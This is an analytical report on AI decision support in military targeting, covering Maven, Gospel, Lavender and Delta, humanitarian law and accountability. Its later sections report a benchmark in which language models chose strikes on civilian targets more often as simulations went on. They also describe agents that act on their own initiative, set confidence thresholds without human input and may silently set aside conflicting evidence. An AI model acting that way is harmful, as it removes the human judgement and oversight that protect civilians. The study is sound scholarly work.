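# Algorithmic decision support in military targeting and the problem of accountability

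## What algorithmic targeting support is, and the law it works under

Algorithmic decision support in military targeting is software that helps armed forces choose whom and what to attack. The software sorts satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and other intelligence, then proposes targets, ranks them, suggests weapons or forecasts civilian deaths. A person decides whether to strike. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades. Machine learning, in which a program derives rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, is newer. Accountability is a problem because a strike that kills the wrong people may rest on a recommendation that the approving officer could not have produced alone, and perhaps could not check.

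The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone footage by machine learning, and by the end of that year it was supporting operations against the Islamic State, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). Google also worked on Maven, but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The war in Gaza brought algorithmic targeting to the attention of a much wider public. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines reports that Israel has used such systems since October 2023 to identify, select and nominate targets. The best known, Lavender, reportedly scored people as suspected fighters. In the Iran war of 2026, US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in under a week, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, with AI tools managing the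 data, according to US Central Command information reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, relays reports that these tools included Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. On 28 February an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 157 people, though later reporting blamed outdated intelligence rather than the AI itself, according to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* By late March every US combatant command (the regional headquarters) was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

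### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gives analysis, predictions or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the term is still disputed, even in Pentagon debates.

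The American Patriot air-defence missile is an autonomous weapon when its crew sets it to "auto-fire", because the system itself then engages the target it has selected. Israel's Habsora, or "Gospel", is a decision-support system. It reportedly recommends targets from pooled intelligence, and a person authorises the strike.

The difference is clearest when the system makes a mistake. If a Patriot in auto-fire mode wrongly marks a person or object as a target (a false positive), it launches a missile unless something intervenes. A false positive from the Gospel causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the safety of decision support depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a bad output.

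That condition can fail without any change to the software. An officer may have a long queue of recommendations and orders to clear it quickly. She must approve each strike before force is used, so there is formally a "human in the loop", but she has no time to open the intelligence behind any of them. Blanchard and Bruun describe such a system as a de facto autonomous weapon. That label is a little too strong, since the officer can still halt the whole queue and an inquiry can still question her afterwards. But her approval filters out almost no false positives. Whether a program counts as decision support therefore depends on staffing, orders and time as much as on its code, and the same program could qualify in one headquarters but not in another. Switching the Patriot to manual mode also changes its category, because the operator then decides whether to engage.

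Much policy nevertheless depends on the label. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that US commanders distinguish between AI that supports and AI that controls the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. They think the omission rests on the mistaken presumption that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgement intact.

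How much it leaves intact depends partly on the kind of output. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort systems into those that describe, those that predict and those that prescribe, with many systems doing more than one. In an example from the ICRC, a modest system classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a more ambitious one reports with 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank which poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. An officer can check the first output by looking at the picture. The second combines an identification, a judgement about threat and a choice of weapon, which she would have to separate to check. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software helps.

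### The targeting cycle, and where software enters

Armed forces organise their attacks in a targeting cycle, in which they set aims, find and vet targets, choose weapons, approve the strike, carry it out and assess the result. The cycle differs between countries. The American version, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases.

1. The commander sets objectives and issues guidance: which kinds of target come first, what identification they require, who may approve what. Software plays little part here. Blanchard and Bruun regard serious AI support for such higher-level aims as more an aspiration than a reality, although wargaming software may influence the aims indirectly.
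2. Staff develop targets. Analysts treat the enemy as a set of systems, an air-defence network for instance, and work down through its radars, airfields and fuel stores to particular sites and people. They vet the intelligence and make nominations, which are proposals of a person, object or place as a target for approval. The nominations that succeed go on a ranked list, while separate lists record what is restricted or off limits altogether. Software now detects objects in imagery, flags people whose behaviour resembles that of known suspects, and ranks the results.
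3. Planners work out which weapons would achieve the effect the commander wants. Software can assist with the choice of munition (one American start-up has advertised a chatbot for the purpose) and with the collateral damage estimate, the forecast of civilian harm that staff make before a strike.
4. The commander decides, and assigns forces. Software can set out alternative courses of action and show which aircraft or guns are available.
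5. Units plan the mission in detail and carry it out. Software can follow the target in the meantime. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone location to alert its operators when a chosen person is at a given place.
6. Staff assess the damage and whether the attack achieved its purpose, and here too software can help to read the evidence.

In practice the phases overlap, and an operation returns to earlier ones. Much of the work happens before the commander's decision, which matters for accountability. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. On that estimate, a commander who approves a nomination is mostly approving a conclusion that other people, and now software, have already reached.

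An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, makes the common defence that the Israeli military confines its AI systems to intelligence-gathering early in the targeting process, with corroboration and legal review coming later. Even if this is accurate, staff largely settle whether a person or building is a military target at all during that early phase. Reviewers will catch a mistake made then if they go back to independent sources, but probably not if they reread the material the software selected.

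The published American cycle is also out of date. The Pentagon revised its doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but has released neither version. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the latest text, which Bloomberg reporters saw, envisages a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a future change.

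Targets enter the cycle as either deliberate or dynamic. Deliberate targets are known in advance. Staff develop and vet them, put them on a list, and either schedule the attack or hold it ready on call. Dynamic targets come up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, such as a missile launcher nobody expected or a wanted commander whom staff have just located. The two types differ in timing, so the same building could be either. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, the same general standards of intelligence apply to both, but staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it.

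Deliberate and dynamic targeting are prone to different errors. Analysts may have spent months carefully studying a deliberate target, but their information can go out of date, and an installation on the list may have changed use since anyone last checked. Information about a dynamic target is fresh, but there is little time to question it. Software can make both problems worse by moving old records towards a strike faster and by shortening the time between detection and decision. It could also reduce both if an army used it to flag outdated records or to search for signs of civilians in the minutes available.

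### Three rules of international humanitarian law

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, and it applies to a strike whether or not a computer proposed it. The central text on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

- Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Where doubt remains about a person, the attacker must treat that person as a civilian (Article 50), and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools.
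- Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) limits attacks on genuine military objectives. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no ratio, and the test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a death toll alone does not settle it.
- Precautions (Article 57) are the practical steps. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

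The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law binds them instead, meaning the rules that states follow in practice because they consider them legally obligatory. The ICRC's catalogue of customary law contains counterparts to all three rules, and the United States and Israel accept the core of these but not every detail. In its *Law of War Manual*, for instance, the Pentagon long denied that customary law included a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, and it adopted a version of that presumption only in 2023.

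The law allows commanders to rely on software up to a point, and can even favour it. Commanders must assess the information available to them from all sources, and a program that can process more of it than their staff could may help them comply. The ICRC accepts this, but holds that humans must make the legal determination, and that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a military objective is unlikely to be enough.

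The harder dispute is about the word "feasible". An army whose software generates targets faster than its staff can examine them might argue that a longer check was not feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that argument, saying that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This seems right, because otherwise an attacker could reduce its own duties by choosing to hurry. It is weaker when the enemy sets the pace, as when a launcher is about to fire. The law also judges commanders by what is reasonable, and *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) warns that if high-tempo operations become normal, a shorter check may come to count as reasonable without any state proposing to change the rule.

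### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose an army's software ranks a warehouse highly as a target, an officer approves the strike, and the army bombs it. Families turn out to have been sheltering inside. The question of who was responsible may then mean any of four things.

The strike had many causes, including the analyst who left an old record in the database, the engineers, the software, the officer and the pilot. A cause can be a machine or a person who did nothing wrong.

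Blame is a moral judgement that, on the usual view, applies only to someone who did wrong and could have known better and acted otherwise. It does not require a bad outcome. An officer who approves a strike without reading the file has acted badly even if the target turns out to be genuine.

Who is legally liable for an unlawful strike depends on the body of law applied. A war crimes prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind, but a state can owe reparation for the strike even if no court could convict any of its soldiers.

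Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It is separate from blame. A commander may fully explain her decision to an inquiry that then clears her, while an engineer who ignored a known fault may deserve blame but never be questioned about it.

Arguments about military AI often confuse these. The ICRC's position that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine or computer program concerns who bears the legal duty. It does not establish that anyone will meet the conditions for blame or conviction after a particular strike, and the ICRC accepts that these systems may make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible. Blanchard and Bruun give two reasons for this difficulty. Nobody may be able to reconstruct why the software produced a given output, and many people make the decisions that shape it, at many stages, some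 of them years before the strike. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for it. In Woodcock and Dorsey's view, legal responsibility remains when software is used but becomes harder to attribute to anyone in particular.

That difficulty may be a real gap, or it may only reflect poor record-keeping and a lack of will to investigate. The answer depends on how the software arrives at its recommendations, how often they are wrong, and what the person who approves them can still judge with the time and information they have. It also depends on who answers for the outcome when a recommendation was wrong and civilians have died, and in which of the four senses.

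## How software finds, combines and ranks targets

US staff use the Maven Smart System, a map-like screen, to view detections from Project Maven's image-recognition models alongside other intelligence and to plan strikes. The most detailed public account, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on Pentagon demonstrations, the book *Project Maven* by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, and unpublished documents from Palantir. Much of this material comes from people who built, bought or sold the system, so it explains the intended workings better than the failures. Even the number of users is unclear. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson gives a figure of more than 25,000 accounts at the end of March 2026, while CSIS extrapolates from Palantir's growth claims to roughly 80,000 users.

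### One vehicle's path through Maven

Suppose an American drone films a mobile missile launcher beside some trees. Maven can combine the drone's video with satellite pictures, infrared and radar images and location tags for the same spot, producing a stream of pictures, each with a time and a position. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in this way, according to Manson's book. Camouflage can defeat the system at this stage, because image recognition cannot find a vehicle that the cameras missed. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets on his front, and he blamed camouflage.

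An image-recognition model then processes each picture. The model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Its makers tune those values on pictures that people have labelled, until the program's answers mostly match the labels. Thousands of people labelled and sorted images for Maven at the start. The model outputs a box around part of the picture, a class such as "vehicle", and a number. On the operator's screen, a yellow box marks the possible target and blue boxes mark off-limits places, such as civilian infrastructure.

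The model can only label objects with the classes it has. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft once cut an early Maven model down to two classes, people and vehicles, because finer distinctions proved too hard. With those two classes, a missile launcher and a milk tanker get the same label. The Pentagon had also hoped to tell men, women and children apart, which a single class for people could not do. An object may also take up as few as three pixels, which leaves little detail to classify. Manson stresses that the models have since improved, notably when the US helped Ukraine to find Russian equipment from 2022. Changed terrain is still a problem for any model of this kind. A model trained mostly on pictures of desert has partly learned what vehicles look like against sand, so it may do badly in snow or woodland.

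The number attached to the box is the confidence score, the result of a calculation shaped by the software's training. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the label is right only if someone has checked that the scores match the actual accuracy on similar pictures. The scores can become inaccurate when the pictures change. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence scores were around 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed this to the news site Defense One, called the system "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

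People set the threshold, which is the minimum score at which the software treats something as a detection. A higher threshold generally means fewer false detections but more missed targets. Suppose an area contains 100 launchers. With a high threshold, the model might mark 50 objects, of which 45 are launchers. Its precision, the share of marked objects that are real targets, is then 90%, and its recall, the share of real targets that it marks, is 45%. With a lower threshold, it might mark 160 objects, of which 80 are launchers. Recall rises to 80%, but precision falls to 50% because the other 80 objects are not launchers. A commander who expects the launchers to fire within the hour will be tempted to use the lower threshold. That may be defensible, but it is a human choice about how many mistakes to accept, and a later inquiry can examine it only if someone recorded it.

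Software links detections from successive frames, or from different sensors, into a track of a single object. The track records a vehicle's speed, direction and history, so operators can follow it after it drives off. Manson recounts a case from 2022 in which the Americans reported what they took for a Russian mobile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. The software can mistakenly link two different objects or fail to link detections of the same one. If a launcher and a farm truck pass under the same trees, the track may follow the truck afterward. If two sensors measure slightly different speeds for one vehicle, it may appear on the map as two.

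Data fusion then combines the track with other information about the place, such as intercepted calls, informants' reports, maps and the positions of friendly units. Manson compares the resulting display to Google Earth, with white dots that show each object's elevation, its coordinates and whether it is friend or foe. Fusion reduces the time analysts spend collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that they used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

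Fusion can also overstate the evidence for a target by counting one source twice. An analyst might put the chance that a vehicle is a launcher at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A report that is four times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is not raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise them to 16 to 4, or 80%. But if the second report summarises the same intercepted call as the first, the chance is still 50%. In both cases, the map may show two sources pointing to one vehicle. Staff can guard against this error if the software records where each report originally came from, but otherwise they will probably not notice it.

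Fusion can also make an outdated record look current by showing it beside newer data. For example, live video of the vehicle may appear next to a years-old database entry that lists the yard as a military depot.

An operator then confirms or rejects the label and may nominate the vehicle. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, nominating takes one click, which moves the detection onto a shared board of targets. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, treat intelligence processing and target nomination as different functions with different dangers, because a system that nominates may let people hand over the decision about who lives or dies. In Maven the two functions are so close together that a detection that barely cleared the threshold can join the same list as a launcher confirmed by three independent sources. Unless the score and any contrary evidence stay attached to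 it, people later in the process will have no reason to treat the two entries differently.

To match the target to a weapon, a recommendation algorithm ranks the available aircraft or guns by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to CSIS, Maven also includes information about nearby civilians in the same interface, although the criteria CSIS mentions from the demonstrations are operational. The algorithm does not check whether the target is genuine, so if a milk tanker has been misidentified as a military vehicle, it will still rank the options for destroying it.

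After the strike, operators watch the result through the same sensors. They can see whether the vehicle burned, but perhaps not what it was, since the strike has destroyed much of the evidence. If staff record it as a launcher anyway, the system's success rate goes up, and a later model trained on those records may repeat the mistake.

Fixed targets usually come from lists that people have built up over decades, while American AI mainly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, according to the unnamed sources on whom *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) largely relies. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite pictures of a listed site pixel by pixel, but apparently only when a reviewer notices something odd and requests it. A building can therefore stay on the list even if no model has processed a recent picture of it.

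### How accurate the image recognition is

Few accuracy figures are public, and the best-known ones are old. In December 2017 the Maven team sent its first model to the Middle East to label video from ScanEagle drones. A week into the trials, it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Newer figures are lower. In an article about the Iran war, Military Times puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they describe models about two years older than those available in the war.

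The drop from 80% to 60% may reflect a harder task rather than worse models. Telling one type of vehicle from another is harder than telling a vehicle from a building, and the two tests may have had little else in common. It is also unclear what "accuracy" measured. The 60% figure could mean that four in ten labels were wrong, which can get civilians killed, or that the model missed four in ten vehicles, which can leave a launcher free to fire.

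The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image models in 2022, rates them more highly. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that they now "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Nadibaidze and colleagues trace the same wording to a speech by the agency's director in May 2024, months after the Bloomberg figures, but no numbers accompany the claim. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports the director as saying that computer vision helped analysts to sort 40% more imagery in a year, but that figure measures volume rather than accuracy. The models have very likely improved since 2024, but the Pentagon does not seem to have made public by how much or in what weather. Until it does, the 60% figure should be read as a past result and the agency's claim as unverified.

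In Maven, an analyst and a model work together, and neither number describes how they perform as a pair. An analyst who checks the yellow boxes can throw out false ones, but she is much less likely to find a launcher that has no box, particularly if the software is meant to spare her from watching the rest of the video.

### Two variants: the Gospel and Delta

Israel's Gospel system recommends structures as targets, including buildings, tunnels, bridges and power installations. It reportedly uses drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data and the movements of individuals and large groups. During the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, researchers in Israeli military intelligence used its recommendations to produce targets, which they passed to the air force.

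A building is harder to identify as a military target than a launcher, because a block of flats that fighters use looks much like one they have never entered. Its military status has to be inferred from who goes there and what they do, so a clearer photograph will not settle it. Some of the targets the Gospel has reportedly recommended are private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. If the suspicion about a person is wrong, the home is also wrongly recommended as a target, which puts everyone in it at risk.

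Nadibaidze and colleagues describe conflicting accounts of what happens next. The Israeli military says that the Gospel extracts intelligence quickly and that researchers, operational staff and legal advisers then examine its recommendations. An insider told the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* that staff worked through a checklist and had no time to study a target in depth. Both accounts could be true of the same procedure, since working through a checklist is a form of examination. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel has also played the system down by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet. But even a spreadsheet affects which buildings the air force bombs if it determines which ones analysts look at first.

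Ukraine's Delta mainly combines and displays intelligence. The defence ministry created it with NATO partners, and the government formally adopted it in February 2023. Commanders use its live maps and other intelligence to decide where and how to attack. Ukrainian forces also use narrower programs. With Kropyva, for example, a scout enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the program sends them to the nearest artillery battery. Another program, GIS Arta, shares enemy positions in real time, and some experts regard it as traditional software without AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish in late 2024 how often Ukrainian forces used Delta, or with what results.

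Wood and colleagues argue that an objection to one military AI system often doesn't apply to another, so people should name the system and its task instead of debating "AI". That seems right for these systems. A test with camouflaged vehicles would show a lot about Maven's models, little about the Gospel's inferences from people's movements, and nothing about a program that forwards a scout's coordinates, where the likely errors are a mistyped digit or a position the enemy has already left.

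### What language models add

Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models can summarise documents, translate and answer questions in ordinary language. In Maven, they process material that the image models cannot use. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Palantir's documents, which CSIS reviewed, list a tool for working with uploaded documents, another that provides interactive assistants, and a third for building new functions without writing code.

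In the launcher's case, a language model might find a three-month-old patrol report of long vehicles hiding under the same trees. An analyst with hundreds of reports to read might never have reached it. But the model may also change "possibly a launcher" to "a launcher" when it summarises the report, and a reader could not detect the change from the summary alone. Image models also make mistakes, but the operator has the picture in front of her. To check a summary, she has to open the source and do the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

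CSIS states that Anthropic's model, Claude, has powered Maven's language-model functions to date, although a dispute with the Pentagon has since put the arrangement in doubt. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and its chief executive said in March 2026 that its products were integrated with Anthropic.

Claude's role in the Iran war is much less certain. CSIS cites press reports for the claim that it was used there at all. Albergotti's sources describe a modest role, in which Claude scans and summarises relevant documents while Maven suggests possible targets and helps staff to set priorities. Military Times describes a larger role, in which Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, but the article names no source for this. Neither account is based on a public document. The two may also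 differ less than they appear to, because a summary that puts the most important sites first is already a ranking.

A ranking of targets by strategic importance cannot be checked against a photograph, as the recognition of a launcher can. Two competent officers could rank the same targets differently, and each could explain why. A model can also produce an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model ranked them.

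A military lawyer has to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to the particular target. A language model asked to draft the legal justification for a strike will usually produce a competent one from whatever is in the file, including a ten-year-old record. Written justifications have been some evidence that a person thought about the strike, but they would not be if a model drafted them. The same model could list what is missing from the file if the military asked for that, and the list would be far more useful to the lawyer.

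### A benchmark of targeting choices

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how three general-purpose language models choose targets: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, the same model played six fictional states through 14 turns of an air conflict. Each turn, every state picked up to three actions from a menu of 30, half of which were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power facilities, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. The study ran 90 simulations, 30 per model, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

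| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

The intervals are wide, and for the number of civilian strikes, only the gap between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 is statistically clear. Simulations with GPT-4o were also less likely than those with LLaMA-3.1 to contain any civilian strikes. The models did not differ reliably in dual-use strikes, and region mattered much less than the choice of model.

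Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a fixed number of expected deaths, averaged from three historical attacks on similar places. The values range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. Across all three models, the average expected deaths for the strikes they selected rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This increase is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone who wants to run a model through a long operation, because a short test before deployment would miss it.

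These numbers are easy to overinterpret. A simulation offered up to 252 choices of action (six states, 14 turns, three actions), so even LLaMA-3.1 rarely picked a civilian target. Drinkall accepts that the models may have been more aggressive because half the available actions were strikes, and the study had no human comparison group. It used off-the-shelf models with no special training for military use. These models have newer successors, and Claude was not tested.

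The set-up also differs from decision support in that the menu labelled its civilian targets as civilian. An officer would presumably notice a recommendation to bomb a refugee camp. She would have more trouble spotting a site that the software had wrongly described as a barracks, which the benchmark did not test. The number of dual-use strikes may therefore be more relevant. All three models chose about 15 to 17 of these per simulation, and although such strikes are not necessarily unlawful, each one requires a careful judgement about proportionality.

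### Agents and the judgement before approval

An agent does more on its own than the tools described so far, which mostly respond to a person. It is a language model with a memory and access to other tools, running in a loop. Given a goal, it plans some steps, carries them out, checks the result and continues until it has met the goal. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that some of these agents are incompatible with meaningful human judgement even if a person approves every strike.

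Her argument concerns four features. For example, a commander might tell an agent in plain language to find missile launchers in a valley. The first picture is dark, so the agent sends another drone without asking anyone (initiative). It links an intercepted remark about "the long truck" to a vehicle in the new picture (interpretation). It breaks the order into smaller tasks and chooses to search roads before farms (goal-orientedness). It accepts a confidence score of 0.6 because tree shade lowered a real launcher's score the week before (dynamic memory). No person set that threshold, whereas with the older software someone had set it and could in principle explain it.

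Participants in international discussions of military AI broadly agree that human judgement must play some part in the use of force. Davidovic says this means, at a minimum, that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. An army's reason for striking one vehicle and not another usually lies in how it combined and analysed the data. If an agent did that work, she argues, the main explanation lies with the agent, and a person who reasons only over what the agent selected is no longer exercising the judgement that the rules were meant to secure. One of the two texts she relies on, the draft from the UN's group of governmental experts, was written for autonomous weapons, so she is extending it to software that advises. This seems fair, since people mostly want human judgement for the same reasons in both cases.

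One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that human judgement already enters when people design and test the agent. She replies that those decisions are too remote to explain a particular strike, especially because the agent rewrites its sub-goals and learns from its own history. The agent's memory strengthens her reply considerably, because after three months of experience it may behave differently from the version that passed the test, while a fixed image model would remain the same. But an army could clear the memory at set intervals, or lock the threshold in ordinary code that the language model cannot reinterpret. Davidovic herself recommends safeguards of roughly the second kind. Her conclusion then applies only to agents without such limits, and it is unclear how many limits an agent can have before it loses the speed that made it attractive.

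Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She doubts that anyone could follow so many decisions in real time without a second AI to interpret the first, and the human would then be judging the second AI's report. This seems right for live supervision but less convincing for later checks, where analysts could redo a random sample of cases by hand from the raw data. They would usefully learn how often the agent goes wrong, but too late to help the people in the sample.

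The most important objection for decision support is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out the suspect's alibi, which is on video. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. The officer's omission would explain the mistake far more than the prosecutor's signature on the papers.

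The analogy works, but it shows that an agent removes the analyst's judgement more than the commander's. Commanders have always depended on intelligence staff, as prosecutors have on the police. If reasoning over someone else's selection were enough to make a judgement empty, commanders' judgement would have been empty long before AI. The police officer knew that leaving out the alibi was wrong, and he can be questioned about it. An intelligence analyst also exercises judgement when she discards a report, and an inquiry can ask her why. When an agent makes the selection, that judgement is lost, and the commander's approval cannot make up for it because approval is a different kind of judgement. On this reading Davidovic's conclusion largely holds, but the remedy would be to keep people in the analysis as well as at the point of approval.

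Agents might also improve human judgement by finding conflicts in the evidence that people miss. In one of Davidovic's own examples, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request mentions a number of trucks. An agent could recognise that the discrepancy is significant, whereas older software might have averaged the inputs or discarded some. Albergotti similarly claims that a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school at Minab. This is a plausible guess about what AI would have caught, but it is not based on a test.

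Both arguments can be right because they concern different uses of the same ability. In another of Davidovic's examples, radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 miles per hour and a camera gives 38, and the agent treats both as readings of the same vehicle. Usually that will be correct and will save time. But an officer who looks at the map afterwards won't see that the readings conflicted, even if there were really two vehicles. If the agent reported the mismatch, she could judge it herself. Armies could therefore let agents add doubts to a target's file but forbid them to remove any. This would be slower, and officers might begin to ignore the warnings if there were too many. Staff would also have to keep doing their own checks, because an agent that reports no conflict may have missed one.

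It is hard to say how much of this is already in use. Davidovic's main illustration is Lattice, a battle-management system from the American company Anduril, but she notes that there is no public evidence that it runs on language-model agents. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, however, calls for agents in battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An example that Palantir published in March 2026 goes part of the way towards this. As CSIS describes it, drone detections go into Maven and then to an agent, which generates insights and recommends possible next steps. CSIS's description does not cover whether the agent would inform its user about the detections it had set aside.

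## How software scores people as suspected fighters

A photograph doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. Software that proposes people as targets therefore uses records of whom they call, which groups they belong to and where they go, and calculates how closely these resemble the records of known fighters. Most of the public detail about one such system, Israel's Lavender, comes from unnamed officers, and the Israeli military disputes their account.

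### How a model produces a score

The process starts with a list of people whom the army already regards as members of the group. Data scientists turn records on these people and on the general population into features, which are measurable facts such as how often someone calls a person on the list or how many times they moved house in a year. A learning algorithm gives each feature a weight so that people on the list get high scores. The software then uses the same weights to score everyone else.

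Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that in February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which only some fighters are labelled and everyone else is a mixture of civilians and unidentified fighters. An ordinary classifier would train on confirmed examples of both fighters and civilians.

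The method doesn't require anyone to establish first who is a civilian, which makes it practical for a whole population but makes its results hard to check. Without confirmed civilians in the data, developers cannot count how often the model wrongly marks one, so someone has to investigate a sample of people by other means. The method works best when the known members are typical of all members. If the army mostly knew about fighters who were careless with their phones, the model will find more people with careless phone habits and miss the fighters who leave their phones at home. As with image recognition, the scores need checking before anyone reads them as probabilities.

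The features that Lavender uses are not public, but Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, described a very similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. According to *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the investigation that first revealed the system, his examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Sariel expected people to choose the features at first and the machine to find more by itself later.

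All of these features have innocent explanations, and war adds more. Families change address each time they flee, and people under bombardment lose their phones or lend them to relatives. If a model was trained on peacetime records, displacement alone could raise the scores of a large part of the population.

### Who counts as a member

The list of known members depends on how people define membership. "Hamas" could mean only the fighters in its military wing, or it could include people who worked for the ministries, police force and civil defence service that Hamas ran when it governed Gaza. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The team's training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants.

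A loose label on one person can raise the scores of people who were never labelled. Suppose the team counts a police officer as a member. His phone records show night shifts, frequent calls to a control room and trips to the scene of each air strike. The algorithm will give weight to these patterns if they help separate "members" from everyone else. An ambulance driver with similar shifts then gets a higher score, and so does an aid worker who often phones the police to arrange protection for food convoys. To lower their scores, the team would have to correct the label and retrain the model, because taking the police officer off the final list would not change how the model scores other people.

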